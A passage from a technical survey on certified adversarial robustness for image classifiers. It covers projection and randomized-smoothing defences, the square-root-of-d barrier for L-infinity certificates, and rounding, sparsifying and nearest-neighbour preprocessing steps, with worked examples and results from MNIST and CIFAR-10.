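| First coordinate times a | 1 | 1 |

Projecting to the nearest point in the adversary's norm is safer here than Euclidean projection, but the map that uses only the strong coordinate is better still. It protects the point a up to a perturbation budget of 1, which is the most any classifier can achieve for two points at distance 2.

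### Weakening the premises

The bound assumes that the clean input x lies in S, which real inputs rarely do. If the nearest point of S is at L-infinity distance η from x, that point is within ε + η of the perturbed input, so the projection returns a point within 2ε + η of x. The classifier therefore has to be right on all points of S within 2ε + η of x, rather than within 2ε. With ε = 2/255 and η = 10/255, this radius is 14/255 instead of 4/255.

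The extra η does not shrink as the perturbation budget shrinks. An input halfway between two points of S with different labels can change class under an arbitrarily small perturbation. Linear projections avoid this problem. Since P(x + δ) − Px = Pδ, the projected point shifts by the same amount whether or not x lies in the subspace.

Projecting to the nearest point in Euclidean distance weakens the bound much more. The perturbed input is within Euclidean distance ε√d of x, so the returned point can be that far from the perturbed input, with all of that distance in a single coordinate. The factor of 2 becomes 1 + √d. In 100 dimensions, a set containing only the clean input 0 and the point (11ε, ε, …, ε) reaches this factor. Adding ε to every coordinate of 0 gives an input at Euclidean distance 10ε from both points, so the projection can return the second one.

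For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the factor is about 56 and the distance to cover is 1.77, more than the range of a pixel. If S is a subspace, the bound on the L1 norm of the effective weights also bounds the shift. This halves the factor and reduces the distance to 0.89, which is still too large for a useful guarantee.

The third premise is that the map finds a nearest point. If it returns a point at most τ farther than the nearest one, the classifier must be correct everywhere within 2ε + τ of x, or within 2ε + η + τ if x is up to η away from S. If the returned point is at most c times as far as the nearest one, and x lies in S, the required radius is (1 + c)ε.

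Either kind of error bound has to hold for every input the adversary can create. Chen and colleagues define their map by Euclidean distance and implement it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it, trained on clean data. A low average reconstruction error on clean images does not limit the error on an image an adversary has chosen to mislead the autoencoder. Rounding and a search through stored examples can meet this requirement exactly, but a learned generative model usually comes with no proof that it does.

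### Randomized smoothing

All of these bounds still require a proof that the classifier is right throughout some region. Randomized smoothing provides one without analyzing the network's layers. It takes any base classifier, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, and outputs the class that the base classifier returns most often.

Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight Euclidean guarantee for this construction. The output cannot change under a perturbation with Euclidean norm below

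(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes about 2. With two classes, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that has the observed p_A. Perturbing x by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two distributions, this shift reduces the probability of class A the most when the base classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. That boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the smoothed label changes when the centre of the cloud crosses it. If the classifier being smoothed is itself linear, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and the certified radius is exactly its Euclidean margin.

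For a neural network, one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if every copy receives the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

The certificate covers a Euclidean ball, so the usual conversion to L-infinity distance divides its radius by √d, as the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.009, or 2.3/255.

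Certifying the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 this way requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. With 100,000 samples, σ must be at least 0.46, almost half the pixel range, and the base classifier must label nearly every noisy copy correctly. Noise this strong hides most of the detail in a 32 × 32 image.

### The square-root-of-d barrier

In February 2020, three groups published results showing that noise of other shapes mostly would not give better L-infinity certificates than Gaussian noise, which is spherically symmetric.

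*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify falls like 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise from a cube has an even worse rate, 1/d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that if noise protects every base classifier against L-infinity budget ε, its typical size in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

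Yang and colleagues proved the most general version, which also covers noise whose distribution varies from input to input. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever a base classifier returns a class with probability at least ½ + s at x, it returns that class with probability at least ½ at every input within ε of x.
- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can tell their noisy copies apart, with probabilities that differ by at least ℓ.

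A scheme of this kind assigns similar probability distributions to nearby inputs and distinguishable ones to distant inputs. Yang and colleagues use cotype, a classical geometric invariant, to limit how well any such scheme can preserve L-infinity distances. If s is small compared with ℓ, ε can be at most of order 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

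In experiments on CIFAR-10, noise with spherical level sets certified more images against L-infinity perturbations than noise with cubical level sets, consistent with the theory. Cubical noise works best against L1 perturbations, as the theory also predicts. As with the weights of a linear classifier, the suitable shape for the noise differs from that of the perturbation set.

The barrier is real, but the second condition is stricter than it looks. Two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel are at L-infinity distance 1, so the scheme has to keep them distinguishable. Yang and colleagues call this requirement very mild, but image classes usually differ in many pixels at once. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white image problem, for example, the ideal classifier averages 5,000 pixels and has a Euclidean margin of 35. It still labels 99.98% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 10, which is ten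 times the range of a pixel. Noise of this size would make single-pixel differences undetectable, but this problem doesn't depend on them. Dividing the margin by √10,000 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.35, compared with an exact radius of 0.5.

The same consideration applies to increasing a photograph's resolution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* reports the argument that larger images tolerate more noise, which would raise the Euclidean radius. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the L-infinity radius stays constant.

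The Euclidean radius also cannot grow much without more noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. For Gaussian noise in high dimensions, this bound limits the radius to roughly 5σ unless p_A is extremely close to 1.

Another way around the barrier is to measure more about the base classifier than the single probability p_A. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many statistics of the base classifier but runs 100 times slower. Double sampling randomized smoothing measures a second probability, using truncated noise. According to the 2023 survey, it can provably certify a Euclidean radius of order √d, which would cancel the √d in the conversion. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only methods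 that use p_A alone.

### The infinity-to-2 norm

A linear projection offers a further escape, because it restricts the directions in which the base classifier can respond. The conversion factor √d is the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation with L-infinity norm 1. If the classifier sees only a projected input, what counts is the largest length after projection. For an orthogonal projection P, this is the infinity-to-2 norm:

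‖P‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Pz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, prove that the L-infinity radius of a classifier f(Px) is at least its Euclidean radius divided by the norm ‖P‖∞→2. Suppose an L-infinity perturbation z of size ε changes the label. Then Pz changes it too, because P leaves Pz unchanged. The Euclidean length of Pz is at most ε‖P‖∞→2, so the Euclidean radius is also at most ε‖P‖∞→2. The argument works for any network f and any input, whether or not the input lies in the subspace.

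The infinity-to-2 norm also equals the largest L1 norm of any Euclidean unit vector in the subspace, which is the largest spread that effective weights can have after the projection. For the line through a and −a, it is 10.9/1.41, or 7.7. Dividing the Euclidean radius of 1.41 by 7.7 gives 0.183, which is the exact L-infinity radius in this case.

For an r-dimensional subspace of d dimensions, the norm lies between √r and √d. The lower limit holds because the squared length of Pz averages r when each entry of z is chosen at random to be +1 or −1, so at least one choice of signs gives a length of √r or more. A projection that keeps r coordinates and drops the rest attains this minimum. A useful projection therefore needs few dimensions and weights concentrated on few coordinates, while still preserving the information in the data.

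In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) turned this into a version of principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding a subspace that captures most of a data set's variation. Their version minimises the reconstruction error subject to a limit on the infinity-to-2 norm. Solving the problem exactly is intractable, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within constant factors of the best error and the best norm. It depends on the ellipsoid method, which is too slow in practice. The 2020 paper uses a faster heuristic that combines ordinary principal components with sparse ones and picks the combination with the smallest bound on the norm.

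Computing the norm is itself NP-hard, and an underestimate would make the certificates invalid. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues therefore compute a proven upper bound. The squared norm is the largest value of zᵀPz over the cube. Suppose someone finds non-negative numbers y₁ to y_d such that

zᵀPz ≤ y₁z₁² + … + y_d z_d² for every z.

Inside the cube each zᵢ² is at most 1, so the squared norm is at most y₁ + … + y_d. The condition on the numbers is easy to verify by computing an eigenvalue. Finding the smallest possible sum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This sum is at most π/2 times the true squared norm, so the bound on the norm is at most about 25% too high.

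Standard solvers struggle with this program even for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. The 2020 algorithm starts by giving every coordinate equal weight. In each round, it computes the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled P, then raises the weights of coordinates where the eigenvector is too large. Equal weights give the trivial bound √d, and later rounds usually improve on it. Every round produces a valid bound, so stopping early affects only how tight the bound is.

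For CIFAR-10, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues projected each colour channel onto 200 dimensions, or 600 dimensions in total. The certified norms were about 17.5 per channel, where the maximum is 32, and 30.2 for the three channels together, where the maximum is 55.4. With this projection, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.0165 instead of 0.009. The norm of any projection onto 600 dimensions is at least √600, or about 24.5, so the best possible subspace would increase the L-infinity radius by a factor of at most about 2.3. A tenfold increase would need a subspace with at most 30 dimensions for the whole colour image.

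These L-infinity results apply in the discrete cosine transform (DCT) basis, not to pixels. The DCT describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and the budget limits the change in the strength of each pattern. The same approach would gain almost nothing on pixels. A good low-dimensional approximation of photographs has to preserve overall brightness, so its subspace contains the uniform image or something close to it. The uniform image has the largest possible spread, √d, in the pixel basis, but a spread of 1 in the DCT basis, where it is a single coordinate.

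The certificates limit changes to DCT coefficients, so they are not comparable with the usual pixel budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Brightening a whole channel by ε changes one DCT coefficient by 32ε, so a DCT radius of 0.0165 covers a uniform change of only about an eighth of a brightness level. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues defend the DCT basis with pictures in which a large change to a few coefficients is visible even though the pixel changes are small. This is a reasonable argument for limiting DCT coefficients as well, but it doesn't show that a limit on pixels is unnecessary.

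Within the DCT basis, networks with a projection step had clearly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a smoothing method without projection. Part of the gain came from larger Euclidean radii. Projection reduces the length of the noise from about σ√d to σ√r, so the network can tolerate a larger σ. At a Euclidean radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, both methods reached 35% certified accuracy, but clean accuracy was about 65% with projection and about 50% without it. At very small radii, the method without projection was better because projection discards a little useful information.

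### Projected randomized smoothing

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also combine projection with smoothing, but certify the whole region that the projection protects. They compute an image's coordinates along the leading principal components, add noise to those coordinates, reconstruct an image and classify it. If the smoothed classifier has a certified Euclidean radius R in this smaller space, no perturbation whose part inside the subspace has length at most R can change the label.

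The certified region is a cylinder. Its cross-section is a ball of radius R in the subspace, and it extends without limit in every direction the projection removes. Because its volume is infinite, Pfrommer and colleagues consider only the part inside the cube of valid images and prove a lower bound on that part's volume.

| Data set and method | Clean accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|
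| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN, projected smoothing | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

SVHN consists of house-number photographs, which need fewer principal components than CIFAR-10 images. The gains in volume look enormous because they multiply across 3,072 dimensions. A factor of 10¹²⁰² on CIFAR-10 is about 2.5 per dimension.

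Volume is also a poor measure of robustness in the worst direction. The radii in the smaller space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the extra volume comes from directions outside the subspace. The largest cube that is sure to fit inside the cylinder has an L-infinity budget of R divided by the infinity-to-2 norm of the projection. Principal components of photographs in the pixel basis usually capture overall brightness, which keeps that norm near √d. The projection therefore barely changes the certificate against an L-infinity adversary who brightens or darkens the whole image.

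Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether the removed directions were a real weakness by attacking an unprotected network with L-infinity perturbations restricted to directions in which the images hardly vary. On CIFAR-10, these were the directions outside the components that account for 99% of the variance. The attack succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size, which fits Tanay and Griffin's idea that boundaries tilt along low-variance directions. A projection onto fewer components blocks this attack completely. However, the restricted attack needed roughly four times the budget of an ordinary PGD attack to reach a comparable success rate. The more efficient attacks use directions in which images vary, and a projection that preserves the images keeps many of those directions.

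## Rounding inputs and keeping only the largest coefficients

A linear projection removes the same directions from every input, so an adversary can use the directions that remain. The parts that rounding and sparsifying keep depend on the input. Rounding moves each coordinate to the nearer of two allowed values, which projects the input onto the corners of a cube. Sparsifying keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which projects the input onto the vectors with at most K non-zero coefficients. Either step can shrink or amplify an L-infinity perturbation, depending on where the clean inputs lie.

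### Binary inputs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked why adversarial training worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network was about 90% accurate on attacked test images, close to its accuracy on attacked training images. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They suspected that robustness needs far more training data for some kinds of data than for others, and studied two artificial data models in which they could prove it.

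The Bernoulli model imitates MNIST, where many pixels are almost fully black or white. It has a hidden pattern θ with d entries, each +1 or −1. The pattern is θ for the positive class and −θ for the negative class. Each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, independently of the others, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Every input is therefore a corner of a cube with side 2.

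Let d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1. A typical input agrees with its pattern in 6,000 coordinates and disagrees in 4,000. The linear classifier w = θ computes agreements minus disagreements, so its signed score is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 98, and the classifier practically never errs on clean inputs. But the exact test divides this score by the L1 norm of θ, which is 10,000, so the robust radius is about 0.2, or 2τ, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The robust error rises from 2% at ε = 0.18 to 50% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.22.

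Choosing other weights does not solve the problem, because the robust radius is a weighted average of the evidence from each coordinate, and in this model no coordinate's evidence has a mean above 2τ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for ε above 3τ, every linear classifier with b = 0 has a robust error of at least 1/6.

The proof treats the evidence from a coordinate whose weight has the correct sign as a mixture. With probability 2τ the evidence is fixed at +1, and otherwise a fair coin toss sets it to +1 or −1. By Markov's inequality, the fixed +1s contribute less than 3τ to the weighted average with probability at least 1/3. The coin tosses contribute zero or less with probability at least 1/2. Both happen with probability at least 1/6, in which case the radius is below 3τ. Weights with the wrong sign only lower the radius. The bound is fairly close to what is possible, since a majority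 vote of three coordinates has a robust error of 35% when ε is slightly above 0.3.

Now add a step that replaces every coordinate by its sign, +1 or −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that starts at +1 or −1, so rounding returns the clean input exactly. The classifier then makes the same errors at every budget below 1 as it makes with no adversary at all. (The two-epsilon bound gives the same answer, because different corners are at L-infinity distance 2.)

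Rounding also reduces the number of training examples needed. Suppose a learner uses a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weight vector. These weights agree with θ in about 6,000 coordinates. A new input scores about 400 with a standard deviation of 98, so the clean error is about 0.002%, but the typical robust radius is only 0.04. Averaging 10 labelled examples raises the radius to about 0.136, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.199, just under the ceiling of 0.2. With rounding, the single-example classifier keeps its 0.002% error at every budget below 1.

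Schmidt and colleagues prove a general version for τ proportional to 1/d^¼, which is 0.1 when d = 10,000. When the perturbation budget is comparable to τ, the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, but one example is enough if the inputs are rounded. At d = 10,000, the constants in their lower bound are too small to rule out that one example suffices without rounding, so the figures above describe this case better than the theorem.

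### Gaussian inputs

In the Gaussian model, the two class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length about √d, and each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^¼, one example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For ε up to ¼, averaging the labelled examples gives a robust classifier once their number reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples, no learning algorithm achieves robust accuracy noticeably better than a coin toss. This bound covers every possible classifier, including those with a projection step in front.

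Suppose θ has independent standard normal entries. After some training examples, the learner's best prediction for a new positive input is a Gaussian centred at some m, and its best prediction for a new negative input is the same Gaussian centred at −m. If no entry of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from positive inputs and add m to negative ones. Both classes then have the same predicted distribution, so no rule can tell them apart. The adversary needs the training data for this attack, but not the classifier.

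This attack fails in the Bernoulli model because the original corner can still be identified after the shift. Gaussian inputs can lie anywhere, so the original input can't be identified from the shifted one in the same way.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.9. If θ is known, the classifier w = θ has a robust error of about one in a hundred million. A learner with one example can reach a clean error of about 0.004%, but the theorem implies that its robust error is at least 47%, whatever algorithm it uses. With two examples, the theorem's bound drops almost to zero, although the simple average needs about 50 examples to bring its robust error down to 2% or 3%.

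### Thresholding on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues tested a softer form of rounding on real images. For pixel values x between 0 and 1, they replaced the network's first convolutional layer with two fixed channels,

relu(x − t) and relu(x − (1 − t)),

with a threshold t such as 0.1. The first channel minus the second is 0 for every pixel value below t and 1 − 2t for every value above 1 − t. If later layers use this difference, the network cannot respond to a change of up to t in a pure black or pure white pixel. Between the thresholds the difference rises with slope 1, so a perturbation of a mid-grey pixel passes through undiminished.

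On MNIST, networks with the layer needed substantially fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. At ε = 0.1, the layer brought networks close to the best robustness known in 2018, with no other change to the architecture or training method. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white, it made no significant difference.

The original MNIST network could have learned these filters, so the fixed layer adds no capacity and mainly saves the network from having to learn them. Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST. If so, success on MNIST would be poor evidence that a defence works on photographs. The experiments used a 20-step PGD attack, whose gradients could be misleading at budgets above t because parts of the layer are flat.

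Hard rounding is unlikely to help on photographs either. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a projection step rounds each to 0 or 1. A small perturbation flips a pixel in the harmful direction only if its value is within ε of ½ on the appropriate side, which happens with probability ε. Each flip changes the pixel by 1, so the average change per pixel is ε, the same as without rounding. Rounding blocks most perturbations but magnifies a few, and it reduces the average change only when pixel values are rarer near the threshold than elsewhere.

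### Keeping the largest coefficients

Most photographs are far from binary, but many are nearly sparse in a suitable basis, meaning that a few coefficients describe most of the image. One such basis is wavelets, which are small patterns at different positions and scales. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) use this property in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* to build what they call a sparsifying front end. It computes the input's coefficients in an orthonormal basis, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back into an image for the classifier.

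If the perturbation does not change which positions the front end keeps, the front end acts like an orthogonal projection onto the K kept basis vectors. The exact test then applies with the effective weights, which now differ from image to image.

Marzi and colleagues give a condition under which the kept positions cannot change. Let λ be the absolute value of the smallest kept coefficient, and let M be the largest L1 norm of any basis vector. By the dual-norm argument, an L-infinity perturbation changes each coefficient by at most εM. A kept coefficient is still at least λ − εM in absolute value, while a coefficient that was zero is at most εM. The positions stay the same if

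λ > 2εM.

The condition is easier to meet with localised basis vectors. A basis vector of length 1 spread evenly over 16 pixels has an L1 norm of 4. With ε = 0.25, every kept coefficient would then have to exceed 2, which is half the largest value it can reach with pixels between −1 and 1. A vector spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an L1 norm of 28. This is why Marzi and colleagues expect wavelets to work better than the DCT.

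The condition also assumes that the clean image has exactly K non-zero coefficients. For a real image, the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one must exceed 2εM. Choosing a smaller K can widen this gap, but it also removes more of the image.

### How much the front end removes

To estimate the benefit, Marzi and colleagues assume that the kept positions do not change and that the weights of w are random. The weights are independent and identically distributed, with mean and median zero. Without the front end, the largest change in the score grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, N. They consider two kinds of attack:

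- A semi-white-box attack moves every pixel according to the sign of its weight in w and ignores the front end. Its effect grows in proportion to K, so the front end reduces it by a factor of K/N.
- A white-box attack uses the signs of the effective weights instead. The reduction is again roughly K/N, apart from powers of ln N, provided that the L1 norms of the basis vectors grow no faster than ln N and that the entries of the basis vectors and of w stay bounded.

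Localisation matters for the white-box result. If the basis vectors are spread over the whole image and the weights are Gaussian, the effective weights are also spread out, and the effect falls only to about √(K/N) of its original size. For K/N = 2%, that is about 14% instead of 2%.

The assumption of random weights is the weakest part of the argument. Training on data concentrates w on directions that occur in the data, as it does with a fixed subspace. Some benefit can remain when the front end keeps only the largest coefficients of the current image, because an SVM combines many training images whose largest coefficients are in different positions. The theorem does not give the size of that benefit for trained weights.

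Marzi and colleagues tested a linear SVM that distinguishes MNIST 3s from 7s. They scaled the pixels to lie between −1 and 1 and set ε = 0.25, equivalent to 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Their front end kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, about 16 of 784, and they retrained the SVM on the sparsified images.

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
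| Semi-white-box | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box | 0% | 94.62% |

Discarding 98% of the coefficients did not lower clean accuracy. For other pairs of digits, the best share to keep was between 1% and 5%.

### Why 94.62% is not a certificate

The white-box attack calculates the effective weights from the positions kept in the clean image. It is the strongest attack only if those positions stay the same after the perturbation. An adversary who can make the front end drop an informative coefficient, or keep a misleading one, may do more damage.

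In Marzi and colleagues' experiments, the white-box attack did less damage than the semi-white-box attack when the front end kept a larger share of the coefficients, even though the white-box attack used more information. They explain that it was aimed at the "wrong subspace". They say iterative attacks would do better, but leave them out because a front end that keeps so many coefficients removes too little of the perturbation to be useful.

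*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) later tested such an attack. In each round, the attack finds the positions that the front end keeps for the current perturbed image and recalculates the perturbation from them. It reduced the SVM's accuracy more than the fixed-position attack did mainly at large perturbation budgets or large K. With 2% of the coefficients kept and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the SVM was still 95.37% accurate under the white-box attack.

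The results were less favourable for a four-layer convolutional network that recognises all ten digits. At ε = 0.2, a one-step attack left the network with the front end at 85.35% accuracy. PGD with 100 random restarts and updated positions left it at 61.04%, compared with 5.12% for the same network without the front end. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, a shorter paper by Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), had reported 84.04% at the larger budget of 0.25. The two papers differ slightly in the wavelets and the share of coefficients they use, but the weaker attack in the shorter paper probably explains much of its higher figure.

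Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also found that most images kept most of the same coefficient positions under attack. For the others, the changes could visibly distort the image but did not necessarily change the label. The overlap in positions was about the same whether the defence failed or succeeded, which suggests that changed positions were not the main cause of the failures. However, the attacks only adapted to changes in the positions and did not search for the most harmful ones. The group that proposed the defence also ran all these tests, and the accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

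### Certificates for sparse representations

Combining the condition on positions with the exact test gives a valid certificate for a linear classifier. For a given K, the positions of the kept coefficients stay fixed for perturbations up to half the gap between the smallest kept and largest discarded coefficients, divided by M. The effective weights give a second radius, which is valid while the positions stay fixed. The smaller of the two is a certified radius, as it was for the linear regions of a ReLU network. This radius can be very small for real images, because their coefficients often decrease gradually and leave no clear gap after the K-th.

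Steunou and colleagues avoid the problem of changing positions by fixing the projection in advance. They use sparse PCA, in which each component depends on only a few pixels. The sparsity is in the projection matrix, not in each image's coefficients, so the adversary cannot influence which pixels the projection uses. For a linear classifier on these features, the exact test with effective weights gives the robust radius directly.

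In the MNIST experiments, each sparse component used 39 of the 784 pixels, or about 5%. A sparse component with L2 norm 1 therefore has an L1 norm of at most about 6.2, whereas a dense one can reach 28. Using sparse components usually lowers the L1 norm of the effective weights, but the certificate improves only if the clean score doesn't fall by as much.

Steunou and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary PCA, each with 100 to 200 components and followed by a small neural network. Under a one-step attack on MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and frogs. The exact certificate does not cover the neural network because it is non-linear, and the theory gives only a Lipschitz bound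 for such classifiers. The reported accuracies come from attacks.

Sparse coding allows the positions to depend on the input but still comes with a guarantee about them. It represents an input X as a combination of a few patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary D that may contain more atoms than there are pixels. A standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the coefficients Γ that minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖₂² + γ‖Γ‖₁.

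The penalty γ sets small coefficients to zero. In *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022) prove a stability theorem for this method and for versions that treat coefficients in groups. The theorem uses a perturbation's local size, which is its largest Euclidean length on the pixels covered by any one atom. For ordinary basis pursuit, if the clean input is sparse enough and γ is at least three times the local size, no atom outside the clean representation becomes active. If γ is exactly three times the local size, no coefficient changes by more than six times the local size, and every clean coefficient larger than that remains active. A larger γ shrinks the coefficients more, which raises both the bound on the change and the size a coefficient needs to be sure of remaining active.

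Suppose γ is three times the largest local size that the budget allows. A linear classifier's score on the coefficients can then change by at most six times that size, multiplied by the sum of the classifier's absolute weights on the atoms in the clean representation. If the clean score is larger than this bound, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

The theorem strictly limits how many atoms the clean input may use. The limit depends on the dictionary's coherence, the largest inner product between two different atoms. With a coherence of 0.1, at most three atoms may be active in any group of atoms that overlap a given one. Using the local size also brings back a factor that depends on dimension. If each atom covers 25 pixels, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 can have a local size of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. Coefficients can then change by up to 3, while no such atom can have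 an inner product above 5 with an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore explains when sparse coding is stable, but it probably certifies few ordinary images at the usual budgets.

### Rounding and sparsifying the two points

In the two-point example, rounding makes w = a less robust. Rounding each coordinate of a to its sign gives a vector of 100 ones, with a score of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. A perturbation smaller than 0.1 changes no signs. Just above 0.1, the adversary can make all 99 weak coordinates slightly negative, and rounding turns each of them into −1. The score becomes 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, so the radius falls from 0.183 to 0.1. Without rounding, a weak coordinate pushed just below zero would contribute almost nothing to the score, but rounding makes it full-strength evidence for the wrong class.

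Keeping only the largest coordinate makes w = a more robust. The clean point becomes (1, 0, …, 0), with a score of 1. To change the label, the adversary needs a weak coordinate that is negative and larger in absolute value than the first coordinate. It can lower a weak coordinate to 0.1 − ε and the first coordinate to 1 − ε, so the weak coordinate becomes the larger one when ε − 0.1 > 1 − ε, or ε > 0.55.

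At ε = 0.45, the adversary can already change the kept position by raising a weak coordinate to 0.55 and lowering the first to 0.55. The label for w = a does not change, because the weak coordinate is still positive. For w = (1, 0, …, 0), however, the score becomes zero when the step drops the first coordinate, so the radius falls from 1 to 0.45. An analysis that assumes fixed positions would give a radius of 1 for both classifiers, while the certificate that accounts for the gap gives 0.45 for both.

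Keeping more coordinates gradually removes the advantage of w = a. The radius for w = a stays at 0.55 up to K = 11, then falls to 0.41 at K = 20 and 0.25 at K = 50. For w = (1, 0, …, 0), the radius is 0.45 for every K from 1 to 99, because the adversary can always make the first coordinate the smallest.

Two small changes to these steps give more balanced results. The first rounds each coordinate to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The second soft-thresholds the input by 0.45, which is equivalent to basis pursuit with the individual coordinates as atoms and γ = 0.45.

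| Step before the classifier | L-infinity radius with w = a | L-infinity radius with w = (1, 0, …, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 1 |
| Round to −1 or 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Round to −1, 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the largest coordinate | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Soft-threshold by 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The outcome depends on how far the clean coordinates are from the point where the step would round or select them differently. Sign rounding requires the coordinates that the classifier relies on to be far from zero, and the weak coordinates here are only 0.1 away. Keeping the largest coordinates requires a wide gap between the informative coordinates and the rest, which these two points have.

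The Bernoulli model has the opposite properties. All its coordinates are far from zero, so sign rounding works perfectly, but they all have the same absolute value, so there is no gap between the largest coordinates and the rest. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, an adversary with an arbitrarily small budget can shrink the 6,000 coordinates that agree with the class pattern. A step that keeps the K largest coordinates then selects the 4,000 disagreeing coordinates first, and for any K below about 8,000 the classifier w = θ misclassifies a typical input.

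## Nearest-neighbour steps

A nearest-neighbour step replaces each input with the closest training example and passes that example to the classifier. It therefore depends on the training set, whereas rounding and sparsifying move an input into a set fixed before any data is seen.

If the classifier labels every training example correctly, the output for an input x is the label of the example closest to x, which is one-nearest-neighbour classification (1-NN). The linear classifier now only supplies the examples' labels, so its margin no longer matters. The robust radius depends only on where the examples lie and on the distance used to compare them. In the two-point example, w = a and w = (1, 0, …, 0) have very different radii on their own, but after the step both assign an input to the positive class exactly when it is closer to a than to −a.

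### A certificate from two distances

Suppose the step uses L-infinity distance. For a correctly classified input x, let s be the distance to the nearest example of the same class and o the distance to the nearest example of another class. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε. The perturbed input is then still within s + ε of a same-class example and at least o − ε from every other-class example. The label cannot change while s + ε < o − ε, which gives

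certified radius = (o − s)/2.

The two-epsilon bound gives the same condition, where s is the distance from the clean input to the target set. A training example has s = 0, so its certified radius is half the distance to the nearest example of another class. In the two-point example, this radius is 2/2 = 1. The certificate is exact here because the origin is at distance 1 from both points.

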